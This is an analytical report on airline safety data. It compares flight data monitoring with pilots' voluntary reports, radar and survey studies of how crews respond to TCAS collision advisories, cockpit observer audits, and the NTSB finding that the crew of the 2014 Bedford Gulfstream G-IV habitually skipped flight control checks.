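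GAO found no case of anyone seeking flight monitoring data in this way, although the American programmes were very new. The airlines' reluctance is some evidence against the South Carolina court's reasoning, but airlines that wanted legal protection also had a reason to emphasise how much the lack of it deterred them.

Fear of punishment alone does not explain why the United States was so late, because British Airways' pilots had the same worry and the airline dealt with it by agreement with their union. The United States also differed in its exposure to civil lawsuits and in having a freedom of information act, which Britain lacked at the time. Equipment probably mattered too, because American airlines still flew many older aircraft, such as the DC-9 and Boeing 727, which were expensive to convert and close to retirement.

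By 1998 the Air Line Pilots Association strongly supported monitoring. In an article included with the foundation's reprint of the GAO report, John O'Brien, the association's director of engineering and air safety, said that pilots had sometimes lacked evidence for their complaints. Recordings could show, for instance, that air traffic control had caused an unstable approach.

### Accidents and the international standard

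No single accident seems to have started flight data monitoring, whereas NASA's reporting system grew directly out of the crash of TWA Flight 514. The most likely candidate in Britain is the crash of a British European Airways Trident near Heathrow on 18 June 1972, which killed all 118 people on board. Its causes included a persistent speed error, the kind of handling that the research programme had been studying since 1963. According to Landells (2017), in *The legacy of Papa India*, the public inquiry called for cockpit voice recorders, which became compulsory on larger British airliners from 1973, better training in recognising a colleague's incapacitation, and closer cooperation between airlines and the regulator. Landells does not mention routine analysis of flight data. The crash may have made the airline more willing to adopt monitoring, but the research had begun years earlier.

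The British work came mainly from engineers' practical questions, though British European Airways also had a commercial reason, since an airline that can land in fog cancels fewer flights. In the United States, the FAA was concerned about accidents in general rather than a particular one. It expected air travel to grow rapidly, which would mean more crashes every year unless the accident rate fell. A White House commission, set up after the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, urged the FAA to finish its rules on protecting safety data, but by then the demonstration project had been running for more than a year.

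The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets common rules for air transport, set the international standard. Since 1 January 2005, Annex 6 to its founding convention has required operators of large airliners to run a flight data monitoring programme, according to Campbell, who served on the organisation's flight recorder panel in 1998. He describes the purpose as managing risk, which means an airline should identify and measure its risks, decide which are unacceptable, act on those and check whether the action worked. The FAA still does not require monitoring, although all major American airlines now do it, according to Werfelman.

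## Matched counts: recorded events that crews did and did not report

Monitoring and reporting cover the same flights, so an airline can check whether the crew filed an air safety report for each recorded exceedance. Airlines seldom publish the results. In 2015, Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert wrote in *Pilots’ Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents* that they knew of no publication on how often airline pilots leave particular kinds of event unreported. The most complete comparison since then seems to come from Cranfield University in England.

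### One airline's events and reports

*Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots' reporting rate* (Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, 2023) covers 123,140 flights by a major European airline between June 2019 and May 2021. The data contained 3,702 exceedances, about three per hundred flights, which the airline had sorted by the type of accident they might precede. Crews reported 398 of them (10.75%). The last two columns of the table are derived from the researchers' counts.

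| Precursor of | Recorded events | Events with a report | Share reported | Share of all recorded events | Share of all reported events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway excursion | 2,327 | 101 | 4.3% | 63% | 25% |
| Loss of control | 895 | 149 | 16.6% | 24% | 37% |
| Controlled flight into terrain | 307 | 55 | 17.9% | 8% | 14% |
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 53.8% | 5% | 23% |

A safety manager who relied on reports would set different priorities from one who relied on recordings. Recorded runway excursion precursors outnumber collision precursors by more than 13 to 1, but among reported events the two are nearly equal in number. A manager who divided 100 hours of work in proportion to reported events would spend 25 hours on runway excursions and 23 on collisions. A manager who used recorded events instead would spend 63 hours on runway excursions and 5 on collisions.

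Neither division is right in itself, since a common event may be harmless. But some evidence suggests that the reports understate runway excursions. Their precursors had the highest average severity index of the four types, though it is unclear how well that index predicts accident risk. Runway excursions are also the most common type of accident, according to 16 years of data cited in *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013).

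*What can we learn from severity index on flight data monitoring* (2023), a companion paper on the same flights, gives examples of the airline's scores. A hard terrain warning, which calls for an immediate climb at maximum effort, always scores 100. A landing at 2.2 g also scores 100, and one at 2.3 g scores 120.

Crews reported 5.6% of events that scored from 25 to 49, 11.2% of those from 50 to 74, and 19.9% of those at 75 or more. The rate rose with severity across these bands, but crews still did not report 435 of the 543 most severe events. They reported 13.6% of events that scored below 25, a higher rate than in the next two bands. Nichanian and colleagues attribute this to collision precursors, which score fairly low on the index although crews often report them. Collision precursors could account for at most 93 of the 134 reports in the lowest band.

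### Why crews report some events and not others

Reporting rules explain part of the difference. Collision precursors at this airline were either resolution advisories or altitude deviations, and according to Nichanian and colleagues, pilots had to report only the advisories. In the first eight months, resolution advisories made up 49% of the collision precursors, or about 63 of 128, and crews reported 71 of the 128. If crews reported every resolution advisory, they reported only about 8 of the 65 altitude deviations, or 12%, which is close to the 13% for loss of control precursors in the same months. The high reporting rate for collision precursors might then come almost entirely from the reporting rule. However, the published counts do not show which events the 71 reports covered, and checking whether crews report every resolution advisory would take a third source, such as radar.

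Crews also have to notice an event before they can report it. The collision avoidance system gives pilots an instruction, and the terrain warning system sounds an alarm. Runway excursion precursors come with fewer warnings and occur during take-off, approach and landing, when the crew are busiest. Nichanian and colleagues suggest that pilots recognise an outside threat, such as another aircraft, more readily than something in their own flying, such as a high rate of descent on final approach. The Sydney captain, for example, believed the flaps had been set in time.

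Some pilots who notice an event may prefer not to report it. Nichanian and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Sieberichs and Kluge, which found pilots more likely to report events connected with weather, procedures or equipment than their own errors. They call this a "self-protection" effect. If it is common, an airline's reports make pilots' errors look rarer and their surroundings look more dangerous than they are.

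Fear of punishment is probably only a small part of why crews leave some events unreported. *How Just Culture and Personal Goals Moderate the Positive Relation* reports a survey of 202 commercial pilots. Fear had a correlation of about −0.2 with reporting errors, both in carrying out a task and in judgement, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. It therefore accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in reporting each kind of error. For deliberate violations, the correlation was −0.42. Shame had almost no relationship with reporting either errors or violations. Belief in the airline's just culture had a stronger relationship than fear, at nearly 0.4 for errors and 0.61 for violations. However, the pilots described their own reporting, and the correlations do not establish that a fairer airline would receive more reports.

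Everyday frustrations also discourage reporting. Haslbeck and colleagues surveyed 86 pilots from a single airline, and 47% said they wrote fewer reports than ten years earlier, while 3% said they wrote more. Short-haul pilots mainly blamed the complicated, time-consuming reporting software, followed by negative feedback from their superiors and the feeling that reports changed nothing. Long-haul pilots put negative feedback first. Antonio Cortés, a human factors specialist interviewed by the Flight Safety Foundation, also counts the belief that a report will lead to change among the strongest influences on reporting.

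At the Cranfield airline, crews reported 15.9% of long-haul events (107 of 674) but only 9.6% of short-haul events (291 of 3,028). This difference is statistically significant. A standard chi-square test on the counts gives a value of about 22.6, and anything above 3.8 is significant at the usual level. Nichanian and colleagues give a value of 0.014, perhaps because they ran the test on percentages instead of counts. They call the difference insignificant and conclude that the type of operation has no influence on reporting. A different mix of events on long flights might explain the difference just as well as short-haul pilots' lack of time or patience.

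The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum warns that people tend to stop reporting a recurring problem after a couple of occurrences, because they get used to it or assume the company already knows. Reports may therefore fall when a problem becomes permanent.

### Limits of the counts

The 4.3% reporting rate for runway excursion precursors may understate how often crews reported real hazards, because many exceedances are false or trivial. At the airline that Oehling and Barry studied, review pilots judged 77% of the high-severity events irrelevant to safety. Nichanian and colleagues do not say how many of their 3,702 events would have been judged relevant in such a review. If 77% of the runway excursion precursors were also irrelevant, and all 101 reports concerned the remaining 23%, crews would have reported about 19% of the relevant events, still leaving about four out of five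 unreported.

The researchers also knew only whether a report existed, not what was in it. A crew who landed too fast in gusty weather might have reported the gusts but not the speed, and the event would still count as reported.

All the flights came from one airline, and two-thirds of the 24 months fell in the pandemic, when the airline flew far less and under unfamiliar rules. The airline used its own severity scores. Another airline with tighter limits for a stable approach would record more runway excursion precursors and, if its crews filed the same number of reports, would have a lower reporting rate.

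### Go-arounds and the pandemic

*Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety* (Li, Nichanian and colleagues, 2022) covers the same 123,140 flights but counts 4,761 events and 1,384 reports, because it includes go-arounds (abandoned landings) as a fifth category. Subtracting the totals without go-arounds leaves 1,059 events, of which 986 (93%) had a report. The share is this high because the airline required a report after every go-around. Including go-arounds raises the overall share of events reported from 11% to 29%, so a reporting rate means little without a list of the event types it covers.

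Li and colleagues state that pilots had to report only go-arounds, which contradicts the statement that they also had to report resolution advisories. If Li and colleagues are right, crews reported collision precursors so often by choice, which strengthens the explanation that outside threats and audible warnings made them more likely to report.

The go-around rule also skews the reports, because crews must report an unstable approach if they abandon it but not if they continue to a landing. Crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches, so the airline hears mostly from the few who followed procedure. Alliance Airlines' policy avoids this by requiring a report of every unstable approach, though practice may differ.

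The pandemic let the airline test which source would reveal a change sooner. The next table uses the researchers' counts of runway excursion precursors in three eight-month periods.

| Period | Flights | Recorded precursors | Recorded per 10,000 flights | Precursors with a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to January 2020 | 82,819 | 1,360 | 164 | 60 |
| February to September 2020 | 26,128 | 667 | 255 | 27 |
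| October 2020 to May 2021 | 14,193 | 300 | 211 | 14 |

The rate of recorded events rose by 55% when flying collapsed, far more than chance could explain. The number of crew reports fell by more than half, but the rate of reports rose from about 7 to about 10 per 10,000 flights. With only 27 reports in the second period, a rise of that size could easily be due to chance. The recordings showed the trend clearly because they contained 25 times as many events as the reports.

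The counts did not show what caused the increase. The researchers think pilots were out of practice, and the increase was concentrated in landings and go-arounds, which demand the most skill. But controllers had also begun to offer shorter routes to the runway, which leave less time to slow down and descend. Jarry, Delahaye and Feron, whom Nichanian and colleagues cite, found that the share of atypical approaches at Paris Charles de Gaulle rose by half while traffic fell by 90%. The text of the pilots' reports could have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not have it.

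Average severity, with go-arounds included, rose from 33.2 before the pandemic to 40.0 in the second period, and most of that increase remained in the third, when it was 38.6. A test in *What can we learn from severity index on flight data monitoring* found that the third period was still significantly worse than the first, although the paper describes the results as a return to pre-pandemic levels and credits the airline's resilience.

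Nichanian and colleagues also see an improving reporting culture. Crews reported 13% of loss of control precursors in the first period, 20% in the second and 36% in the third. The last figure is based on only 58 events, but the increase is too large to be chance. The overall share of events reported rose only from 10.6% to 12.9%, because runway excursion precursors, which crews seldom report, grew from 60% to 74% of all events. It is unclear from the counts whether crews had become more willing to report or simply had more time on a reduced schedule.

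### What pilots remember

Haslbeck and colleagues studied the same question without recordings. In an anonymous survey, they asked 86 pilots how many events of each of 35 kinds they had experienced in the past twelve months, and how many of these they had reported. The table gives some of the results, with the number of reports calculated from the published percentages.

| Event | Times experienced | Times reported | Share reported |
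|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of separation from another aircraft | 34 | 9 | 26% |
| Hard landing | 17 | 4 | 24% |
| Unintended deviation in heading or altitude | 45 | 1 | 2% |
| Unstable approach continued to landing | 103 | 1 | 1% |
| Unruly passengers | 108 | 20 | 19% |
| Smell in the cabin | 127 | 18 | 14% |
| Fatigue, illness or stress | 687 | 13 | 2% |
| Incorrect take-off data or performance calculation | 156 | 0 | 0% |

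The order resembles the one at the Cranfield airline, with conflicts between aircraft near the top and unstable approaches near the bottom. The pilots knew about all of these events, so failing to notice them cannot fully explain the low figures. They may not have thought the events worth reporting. The pilots also graded how well the crew had handled each event. The researchers used these grades to calculate a second figure, which excludes events the crew had fully under control and assumes that all the reports concerned the remaining ones. On that basis, pilots reported all 4 of the remaining hard landings but only 1 of the 32 remaining unstable approaches.

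These numbers depend on memory and on what each pilot counts as an event. Some pilots recalled up to 1,000 deviations from standard procedures in the year, while others recalled none. The method may exaggerate the gap, because both pilots on a flight can remember an event that only one of them reported. That might double the number of unreported events, but it could not turn a true reporting rate of 50% into 1%.

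### What flight data cannot show

The recorded data include when the pilots transmit on the radio, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), but monitoring data do not include what anyone said. A misheard clearance therefore does not show up in monitoring data if the crew fly the wrong instruction accurately.

In one such case, a pilot reported that air traffic control had cleared the crew for a departure route called SOBRA 3L. The crew discussed that route before take-off, but they had programmed SOBRA 1S into the aircraft and flew it. The flight need not have been steep, fast or low, and software that compared the aircraft's path with the programmed route would have found no deviation, so only someone who knew the clearance could see the mistake.

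*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* analysed the 2,208 voluntary reports that a European airline had filed under "pilot error" from 2002 to the summer of 2019, or about 126 a year. One pilot reported telling the ground staff that the parking brake was on when it was not, and blamed "classic distraction and fatigue". Some reports described the crew's errors, and others described the conditions behind them, which confidential reports covered more fully than ordinary ones. Pilots wrote least often about incidents that began with a poor decision, although their reports were the source that could best explain those decisions.

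Even when the recorder captures an event, the data may lack the facts needed to judge how serious it was. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum compares two long landings that one airline's software graded only by the distance from the start of the runway to touchdown. A landing at Dubai received the most serious grade, red, although the aircraft still had more than three kilometres of dry runway ahead. A landing at New Delhi touched down slightly closer to the start of the runway and received the lower grade, amber. An analyst who looked only at red events would have missed the New Delhi landing, although the aircraft had an 11-knot tailwind and less than two kilometres of runway left, there were rain showers in the area, and the crew had to brake manually.

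Flight data also captures only some near misses between aircraft. If two aircraft come too close without setting off the collision avoidance system, the crew's account may be the airline's only record.

Cabin events are even further from what the recorder measures. CHIRP's *Annual Aviation Report FY2023-24* (2024) counts 489 reports that the confidential British programme accepted that year. Cabin crew wrote 65% of them, or about 318, while airline pilots and other professional flight crew wrote 20%, or about 98. An airline safety office working from flight data alone would have no equivalent of most of these reports.

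Fatigue is probably the largest gap. The pilots in the survey remembered about eight occasions each in a year when fatigue, illness or stress had reduced their ability to fly, and thought the crew had not fully contained the consequences in nearly half of them. A recorder may capture a tired crew's late flap selection or heavy landing, but it does not measure fatigue.

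## Checks by a third source: radar, anonymous surveys and cockpit observers

The Cranfield counts leave out any event that the airline's software missed and the crew did not report. Ground radar, anonymous surveys and cockpit observers can each reveal such events because they do not depend on the airline's event definitions or the crew's decision to file a report.

### Collision avoidance systems in the wrong mode

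An airliner's transponder, the radio that answers ground radar, also transmits the status of the on-board collision avoidance system, TCAS. One TCAS mode alerts pilots to nearby traffic but gives no resolution advisories. Pilots may select this mode after certain failures, such as the loss of an engine, and sometimes do so briefly during parallel approaches.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, checked 14 days of radar recordings of airline flights over western and central Europe. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, found that 696 of 122,068 flights (0.6%) spent at least five minutes in this mode above about 10,000 feet. On another 1,715 flights (1.4%), TCAS was switched off, out of service or not installed.

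The researchers believe that most of the 696 crews had selected the wrong mode. A crew can easily overlook this, because the display still shows the surrounding traffic. In that mode the crew receive no resolution advisories, so they have none to report and software that searches for them finds nothing. An airline could write an event definition for the wrong mode if its recorders store the setting, but somebody would first have to suspect the problem.

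### How crews flew resolution advisories

When TCAS issues an advisory, the transponder can send the details to the ground. Michalski and Drozdowski used these messages to judge how crews responded, without needing anything from the airlines. Twelve months of radar data, covering more than nine million flight hours, contained 1,256 first advisories. The researchers excluded any that lasted less than eight seconds, because the pilots might not have had time to respond. That left 1,184 in the 2020 edition, the figure FlightGlobal reported, and 1,176 after a later edition removed duplicates. They could not judge 144 of these, because the messages did not include the vertical speed limit the pilots had to respect.

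For the remaining 1,032, the researchers compared the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed the advisory required. They counted the advisory as followed if the aircraft had reached that speed, and otherwise classed the response as too weak, excessive or opposite (in the wrong vertical direction). By this fixed-rate method, crews followed 38% of advisories and responded to 34% in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international associations of pilots and controllers to their members, repeated both figures and called the trend alarming.

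Eight seconds is a harsh test, because the international standard allows a pilot five seconds to react and then assumes an acceleration of a quarter of g, which changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. If TCAS tells the crew of an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute to level off, a pilot who follows the standard exactly will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds later. The radar's timing makes the test a little easier, since an advisory may have begun up to four seconds before the radar system registered it.

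Results improved when the researchers judged the same kind of response later in the advisory. Each row of the table includes only advisories that lasted at least until that point, so the rows cover partly different flights.

| Time after the advisory | Advisories judged | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 4% |
| 12 seconds | 875 | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
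| 16 seconds | 706 | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |

After experts commented on the first edition, the researchers added a reaction-time method. It allows for the five seconds, the limit on acceleration and an error of 300 feet per minute in the radar data, and it gives credit to crews moving toward the required speed. It counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction since the advisory. The next table applies both methods at eight seconds and leaves out three advisories to maintain vertical speed.

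| Advisory | Number | Followed, fixed-rate | Followed, reaction-time | Opposite, fixed-rate | Opposite, reaction-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 33 | 44 | 26 | 4 |
| Descend | 122 | 31 | 41 | 7 | 5 |
| Level off | 759 | 324 | 476 | 315 | 1 |
| Total | 1,029 | 388 (38%) | 561 (55%) | 348 (34%) | 10 (1%) |

Nearly all the opposite responses came from level-off advisories, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft approaches its assigned altitude quickly and another aircraft is at the next level. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), a magazine article about the first edition, described these crews as having increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it. The reaction-time method found one such case in 759. The later edition explains that most of the others were slow to level off, including one aircraft that responded after more than 20 seconds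 and still passed 952 feet from the other. The 34% is therefore a poor measure of how often pilots manoeuvre the wrong way.

The poor results for climb and descent advisories are harder to dismiss, because crews followed at most about a third of them by any of the researchers' methods. Crews also responded too weakly to 45 of the 81 that lasted at least 16 seconds, which is long enough that reaction time doesn't explain it. By the reaction-time method, airline crews followed 59% of all advisories and business jet crews followed 40%.

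Michalski and Drozdowski think the fixed-rate method may over-count opposite responses, but want data recorded on board to settle which method is better. Airlines hold such data and regularly check their crews' responses, but they typically do not share the results, so EUROCONTROL had to use data collected on the ground.

### What pilots said in an anonymous survey

Before the radar study, estimates of how often crews failed to follow advisories ranged from 1% to 35%. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) traces the low figures to keyword searches of databases by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, which found 4% worldwide and 1% in Europe. Such searches find only the cases that someone described in the expected words. The 35% came from data collected in 2011 and included every kind of incorrect response: 21% of advisories were flown at the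 wrong vertical speed, 11% got no reaction and 3% were flown in the opposite direction.

EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed pilots anonymously about the previous five years and received 3,800 responses from 90 countries. Flight Safety Foundation's *TCAS Resolution Advisory Safety Study* (2016) was one of the open invitations to take part.

The organisers did not ask for an exact number of advisories, so they had to estimate the share not followed. Of the 1,321 pilots who said how many advisories they had experienced, 760 had experienced one, 395 two and 166 three or more. Counting "three or more" as three gives 2,048 advisories. In the same group, 194 pilots had experienced at least one advisory that was impossible to follow or that the crew did not follow precisely, but only 139 said how many times this had happened. EUROCONTROL assumed that the other 55 would have answered in the same proportions,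 which gives 229 such advisories, or 11% of the 2,048.

This figure is rough because pilots who had ignored an advisory may have been less willing to take part, or more willing if they wanted to explain themselves. EUROCONTROL points out that many respondents were admitting to breaking international and company rules.

### Why radar and pilots disagree

Under the fixed-rate method, crews flew 62% of advisories incorrectly, 51 percentage points more than the survey implies. Under the reaction-time method, the radar figure is 45%, so about a third of the gap (17 points) comes from how strictly the researchers defined a correct response.

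For the rest, the figures below compare the kinds of mistake. The survey asked pilots what they had done instead of following the advisory, and the first column applies their answers to the 11%. The second column comes from the reaction-time method at eight seconds.

| What the crew did | Survey, share of all advisories | Radar, share of advisories judged |
|---|---|---|
| No manoeuvre | 5% | 9% |
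| Less than required | 4% | 31% |
| More than required | 1% | 4% |
| Manoeuvred the opposite way | 1% | 1% |

Pilots' survey answers and radar data give roughly the same rate of manoeuvres in the wrong direction, and fairly similar rates of no response. Most of the difference is in weak responses, which account for 27 of the remaining 34 points. A pilot who climbs too gently when TCAS orders a climb probably remembers following the advisory. The survey question included advisories that crews had not followed precisely, so these pilots should have counted themselves if they had noticed. Some may have noticed but thought it did not matter, and the answers do not distinguish them from those who did not notice.

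The sources also cover different encounters. The survey was worldwide and included advisories too short for the radar study. Pilots reported that 46% of the advisories they did not follow occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed. The radar study found no such pattern, but only 27 of its 1,029 advisories occurred that low, far too few to rule it out.

An airline that relied on its pilots' memories would therefore know roughly how often they ignored TCAS but badly underestimate how often they responded too weakly. Flight data monitoring is well suited to finding weak responses because the recorder stores the vertical speed.

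### Reasons that only pilots could give

Radar could not show why a crew had not followed an advisory. In the survey, 131 pilots gave a reason. Of these, 59 (45%) had decided to avoid the other aircraft visually, 20 (15%) said the advisory had ended before they could respond, and 14 (11%) said they were too close to the ground. Six did not trust the system, and five had received a contradictory instruction from air traffic control.

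International rules require pilots to follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. EUROCONTROL judged that about 38% of the reasons for not following one might be legitimate, including being close to the ground and advisories that were too short. It did not accept having the other aircraft in sight as a reason, because the pilots cannot know what that aircraft will do next and may be looking at the wrong one.

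EUROCONTROL describes a business jet that was approaching an airport when its crew received a TCAS instruction to climb. They could see a small Cessna and continued descending, but did not realise that it was descending too. The two aircraft passed at the same height, about 370 metres apart. If the crew had climbed, the vertical distance would have been more than 250 feet. The Cessna's pilot did not see the jet until the last moment.

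What an airline should do about a poor response depends on the reason for it. More practice at flying the manoeuvre would help a crew who climbed too gently, but not a crew who saw the other aircraft and trusted their own judgement over the advisory. However, the survey's reasons come only from pilots who knew they had not followed an advisory, so they cannot explain weak responses that pilots did not notice. They also cannot explain what happened on a particular flight, and for that the airline would need to contact the crew confidentially.

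### Observers in the cockpit

A line operations safety audit puts a trained observer in a spare cockpit seat on ordinary flights. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with US airlines in the 1990s, and the International Civil Aviation Organization later endorsed it. The observer records the difficulties the crew face, such as bad weather or a late runway change, and the errors they make. For each error, the observer also records whether either pilot notices it and what happens next. Crews may refuse to be observed, and the audit records do not name them.

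Recorders and reports can both miss an error that the crew didn't notice and that had no effect on the flight, but an observer can write it down at the time. On the Virgin Australia flight into Sydney, an observer might have seen the captain forget to reset the target altitude, and the first officer fail to notice, before the aircraft began to level off. On the flight that followed the wrong departure route, an observer listening to the radio could have compared the clearance with the route the crew had programmed, even if neither pilot realised the mistake. Observers also see how a crew catch an error, for example when one pilot questions a setting and the other corrects it. The recorder may store only the correction, and few pilots would report something they had put right within seconds.

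The main objection to cockpit observers is that crews behave differently when watched. They may read checklists more carefully and take fewer shortcuts, as they would with an examiner on board. The audits try to reduce this effect by promising that nothing the observer writes can lead to punishment. Their defenders add that observers still record many deliberate departures from procedure, which crews on their best behaviour would presumably avoid first.

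That reply shows that crews do not hide everything, but not that they behave normally. If being watched mostly makes crews more careful, the number of errors recorded in an audit is a minimum. The audit is a less reliable guide to which errors are most common, because an observer's presence probably discourages deliberate short cuts more than accidental slips.

Audits also cover few flights. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one TCAS resolution advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, an audit of 300 two-hour flights would have roughly a one in eleven chance of including at least one. Observers can therefore collect plenty of evidence about everyday errors but almost none about how crews respond to TCAS.

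## Accident investigations that reopened the records of earlier flights

After an accident, investigators can check recordings of earlier flights by the same crew, aircraft or airline to find out whether the fatal behaviour was new. Better warnings or cockpit design might prevent a repeat if a crew forgot a step once, but if they always left it out, someone could have noticed months earlier.

The findings from an accident flight alone often don't show whether the pilot regularly flew that way. On 22 May 2010, an Air India Express Boeing 737 overran the runway at Mangalore and fell into a gorge, killing 158 of the 166 people on board. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2011), the court of inquiry blamed the captain for continuing an unstable approach despite three calls from the first officer to go around and several ground proximity warnings. Those findings cover a single approach, and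 investigators would need recordings of the captain's earlier flights to tell whether he often landed from approaches like it.

Airlines can also search the records of earlier flights after an event in which nobody was hurt. After an unstable approach into Darwin in February 2025, Alliance Airlines searched six months of its flight data for similar approaches, according to ATSB (2025).

### A take-off with locked controls

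The most detailed example involves a business jet rather than an airliner. On the evening of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV tried to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with two pilots, a flight attendant and four passengers on board. The account below follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015).

The G-IV has a gust lock, which holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder still so that wind cannot damage them while the aircraft is parked. The pilots should release it before starting the engines. Afterwards, one pilot should move each control from stop to stop, which would reveal a lock that was still on. The crew did neither, and the cockpit voice recorder picked up no mention of a checklist in the 11 minutes between boarding and reaching the runway.

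As the aircraft turned onto the runway, the pilots saw a message that a device limiting the force on the rudder had come on. They discussed it briefly and carried on, as the flight manual allowed. When the captain pushed the throttles forward, the throttles stopped well short of their usual position because a mechanical interlock restricts them while the gust lock is on. He engaged the automatic throttle, which moved them somewhat further. The table shows what happened next.

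| Seconds after brake release | Speed (knots) | Runway left (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 44 | 6,442 | Captain engages the automatic throttle |
| 25 | 125 | 4,112 | Other pilot calls for the captain to raise the nose |
| 26 | 129 | 3,898 | Captain first says that the lock is on |
| 32 | 150 | 2,532 | One pilot cuts hydraulic pressure to the controls |
| 36 | 162 | 1,373 | Braking begins |
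| 40 | 156 | 326 | Captain or other pilot reduces power |
| 41 | 151 | 0 | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The captain said seven times in 13 seconds that the lock was on, and the other pilot never replied. The crew cut the hydraulic pressure, probably to try to free the lock. Some G-IV pilots did this on the ground, but at 150 knots the air pressing on the elevator made the lock too stiff to release by hand. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft could have stopped on the paved surface if the crew had both braked and reduced power within about 11 seconds of the captain's first remark. They braked after 10 seconds but reduced power only after 14.

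The aircraft crossed the grass beyond the runway, hit an antenna and came to rest in a ravine, where it caught fire. The NTSB judged the impact survivable, but the fire spread too fast for anyone to escape, and all seven people died.

The interlock should have prevented the take-off by stopping the throttles after 6 degrees of movement, too little for the aircraft to gain much speed. On nine other G-IVs that investigators tested, the throttles moved between 18 and 24 degrees. The FAA had approved the system after reviewing engineering drawings, without a working test. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the missing control check, the attempt to take off with the lock on and the late decision to stop. It listed as contributing factors the faulty interlock, the FAA's failure to notice the fault and the crew's habitual neglect of checklists.

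### What the memory card contained

Investigators based the word "habitual" on data from the memory card in the aircraft's quick access recorder. The card held data from 303 flight hours and 176 take-offs between 31 August 2013 and the accident, all flown by the same two pilots. Investigators counted a control check as complete if the elevators, ailerons and rudder all moved from stop to stop, and as partial if only one or two did.

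Investigators found that the crew had done a complete flight control check before 2 of their previous 175 take-offs and a partial check before 16. Before the other 157 (90%), the crew did not move any of the three controls through its full range. The NTSB reported that the crew omitted a complete check before 98% of the take-offs, though 173 out of 175 is closer to 99%.

The omissions also became more frequent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the checks by take-off number. The crew made at least a partial check before 8 of the first 14 take-offs, including both complete checks, but before only 10 of the next 161. Both pilots had passed a training course in September 2013, within three weeks of the first recording. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt pointed out that they could not have passed if they had left out checklists or control checks. They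 evidently knew how to do the check and did it when an instructor was watching.

The crash-protected recorder alone would have provided weaker evidence. It kept at least 25 hours of data, or about 14 take-offs at this aircraft's average flight length. The last partial check was 12 flights before the accident, so those take-offs would have suggested a habit, but they could not have shown how long it had lasted or that it had grown worse.

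The card also showed that on the previous 20 take-offs, the crew had pushed the throttles forward in one continuous movement to nearly twice the angle at which they stuck at Bedford. On every earlier take-off, the growing airflow had begun to lift the elevators at between 60 and 80 knots. At Bedford the elevators did not move, and neither pilot seems to have noticed.

The NTSB called the omissions intentional, which goes a little beyond what the recordings can establish, since they show only that the controls did not move. Its best argument is that two experienced pilots are unlikely to forget the same step 157 times. A pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times several years earlier remembered him making a complete check every time, though without reading from a checklist. The NTSB therefore suspects procedural drift, in which people gradually drop a step that never seems to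 reveal a problem. The two pilots had flown together for all of the aircraft's hours in 2014, so there was no newcomer to question what they did.

### Who could have seen the data

SK Travel, which operated the jet, had no flight data monitoring programme, and the NTSB found no other way the company could have detected the omissions. It had one aircraft and three employees, all of whom were on board. The chief pilot, who was responsible for ensuring that crews followed procedures, was the second pilot on the accident flight. He was also the director of maintenance, so he was probably the person best placed to remove the card and have it analysed, even though he was one of the two pilots it recorded.

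Accounts differ slightly on who discovered the pattern. The NTSB describes its own review of the card, while Tom Huff, Gulfstream's aviation safety officer, credited the manufacturer's monitoring programme in a web discussion reported by NBAA (2020). Gulfstream took part in the investigation, so both accounts may be partly right. Huff also said that the finding changed the investigation entirely, because it showed that an apparent freak event was a habit. His remark implies that Gulfstream did not know about the habit before the crash, and neither account mentions anyone analysing the data earlier.

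Outside auditors had visited twice. In 2012 the second auditor wrote that "best practices are consistently employed in all facets of the program", but did not watch a flight because none was scheduled. An observer might not have discovered much anyway, because the pilots behaved properly in training. Occurrence reports were also unlikely to reveal the omissions, since only the two pilots knew about them and the company's manual warned that they could lose their jobs for wilfully disregarding procedures.

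A monitoring programme could easily have found the pattern, but only if someone had defined a missing control check as an event. Removing names from the recordings would not make the pilots anonymous at a company with only two, so an outside organisation would have had to do the analysis. A service that did this had been available to business operators since 2005, but joining was voluntary.

### How often other crews skipped the check

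The NTSB could not tell whether the Bedford crew were unusual, because nobody had measured how often business jet crews made the check. It asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), the American trade body for companies that use their own aircraft, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* covers 143,756 flights from 2013 to 2015, by 379 business aircraft of more than 30 types. The table compares these flights with the Bedford jet's 175 take-offs before the accident.

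| Check before take-off | Bedford crew | Business aircraft in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 (1%) | 118,375 (82%) |
| Partial | 16 (9%) | 22,458 (16%) |
| No valid check of any control | 157 (90%) | 2,923 (2%) |

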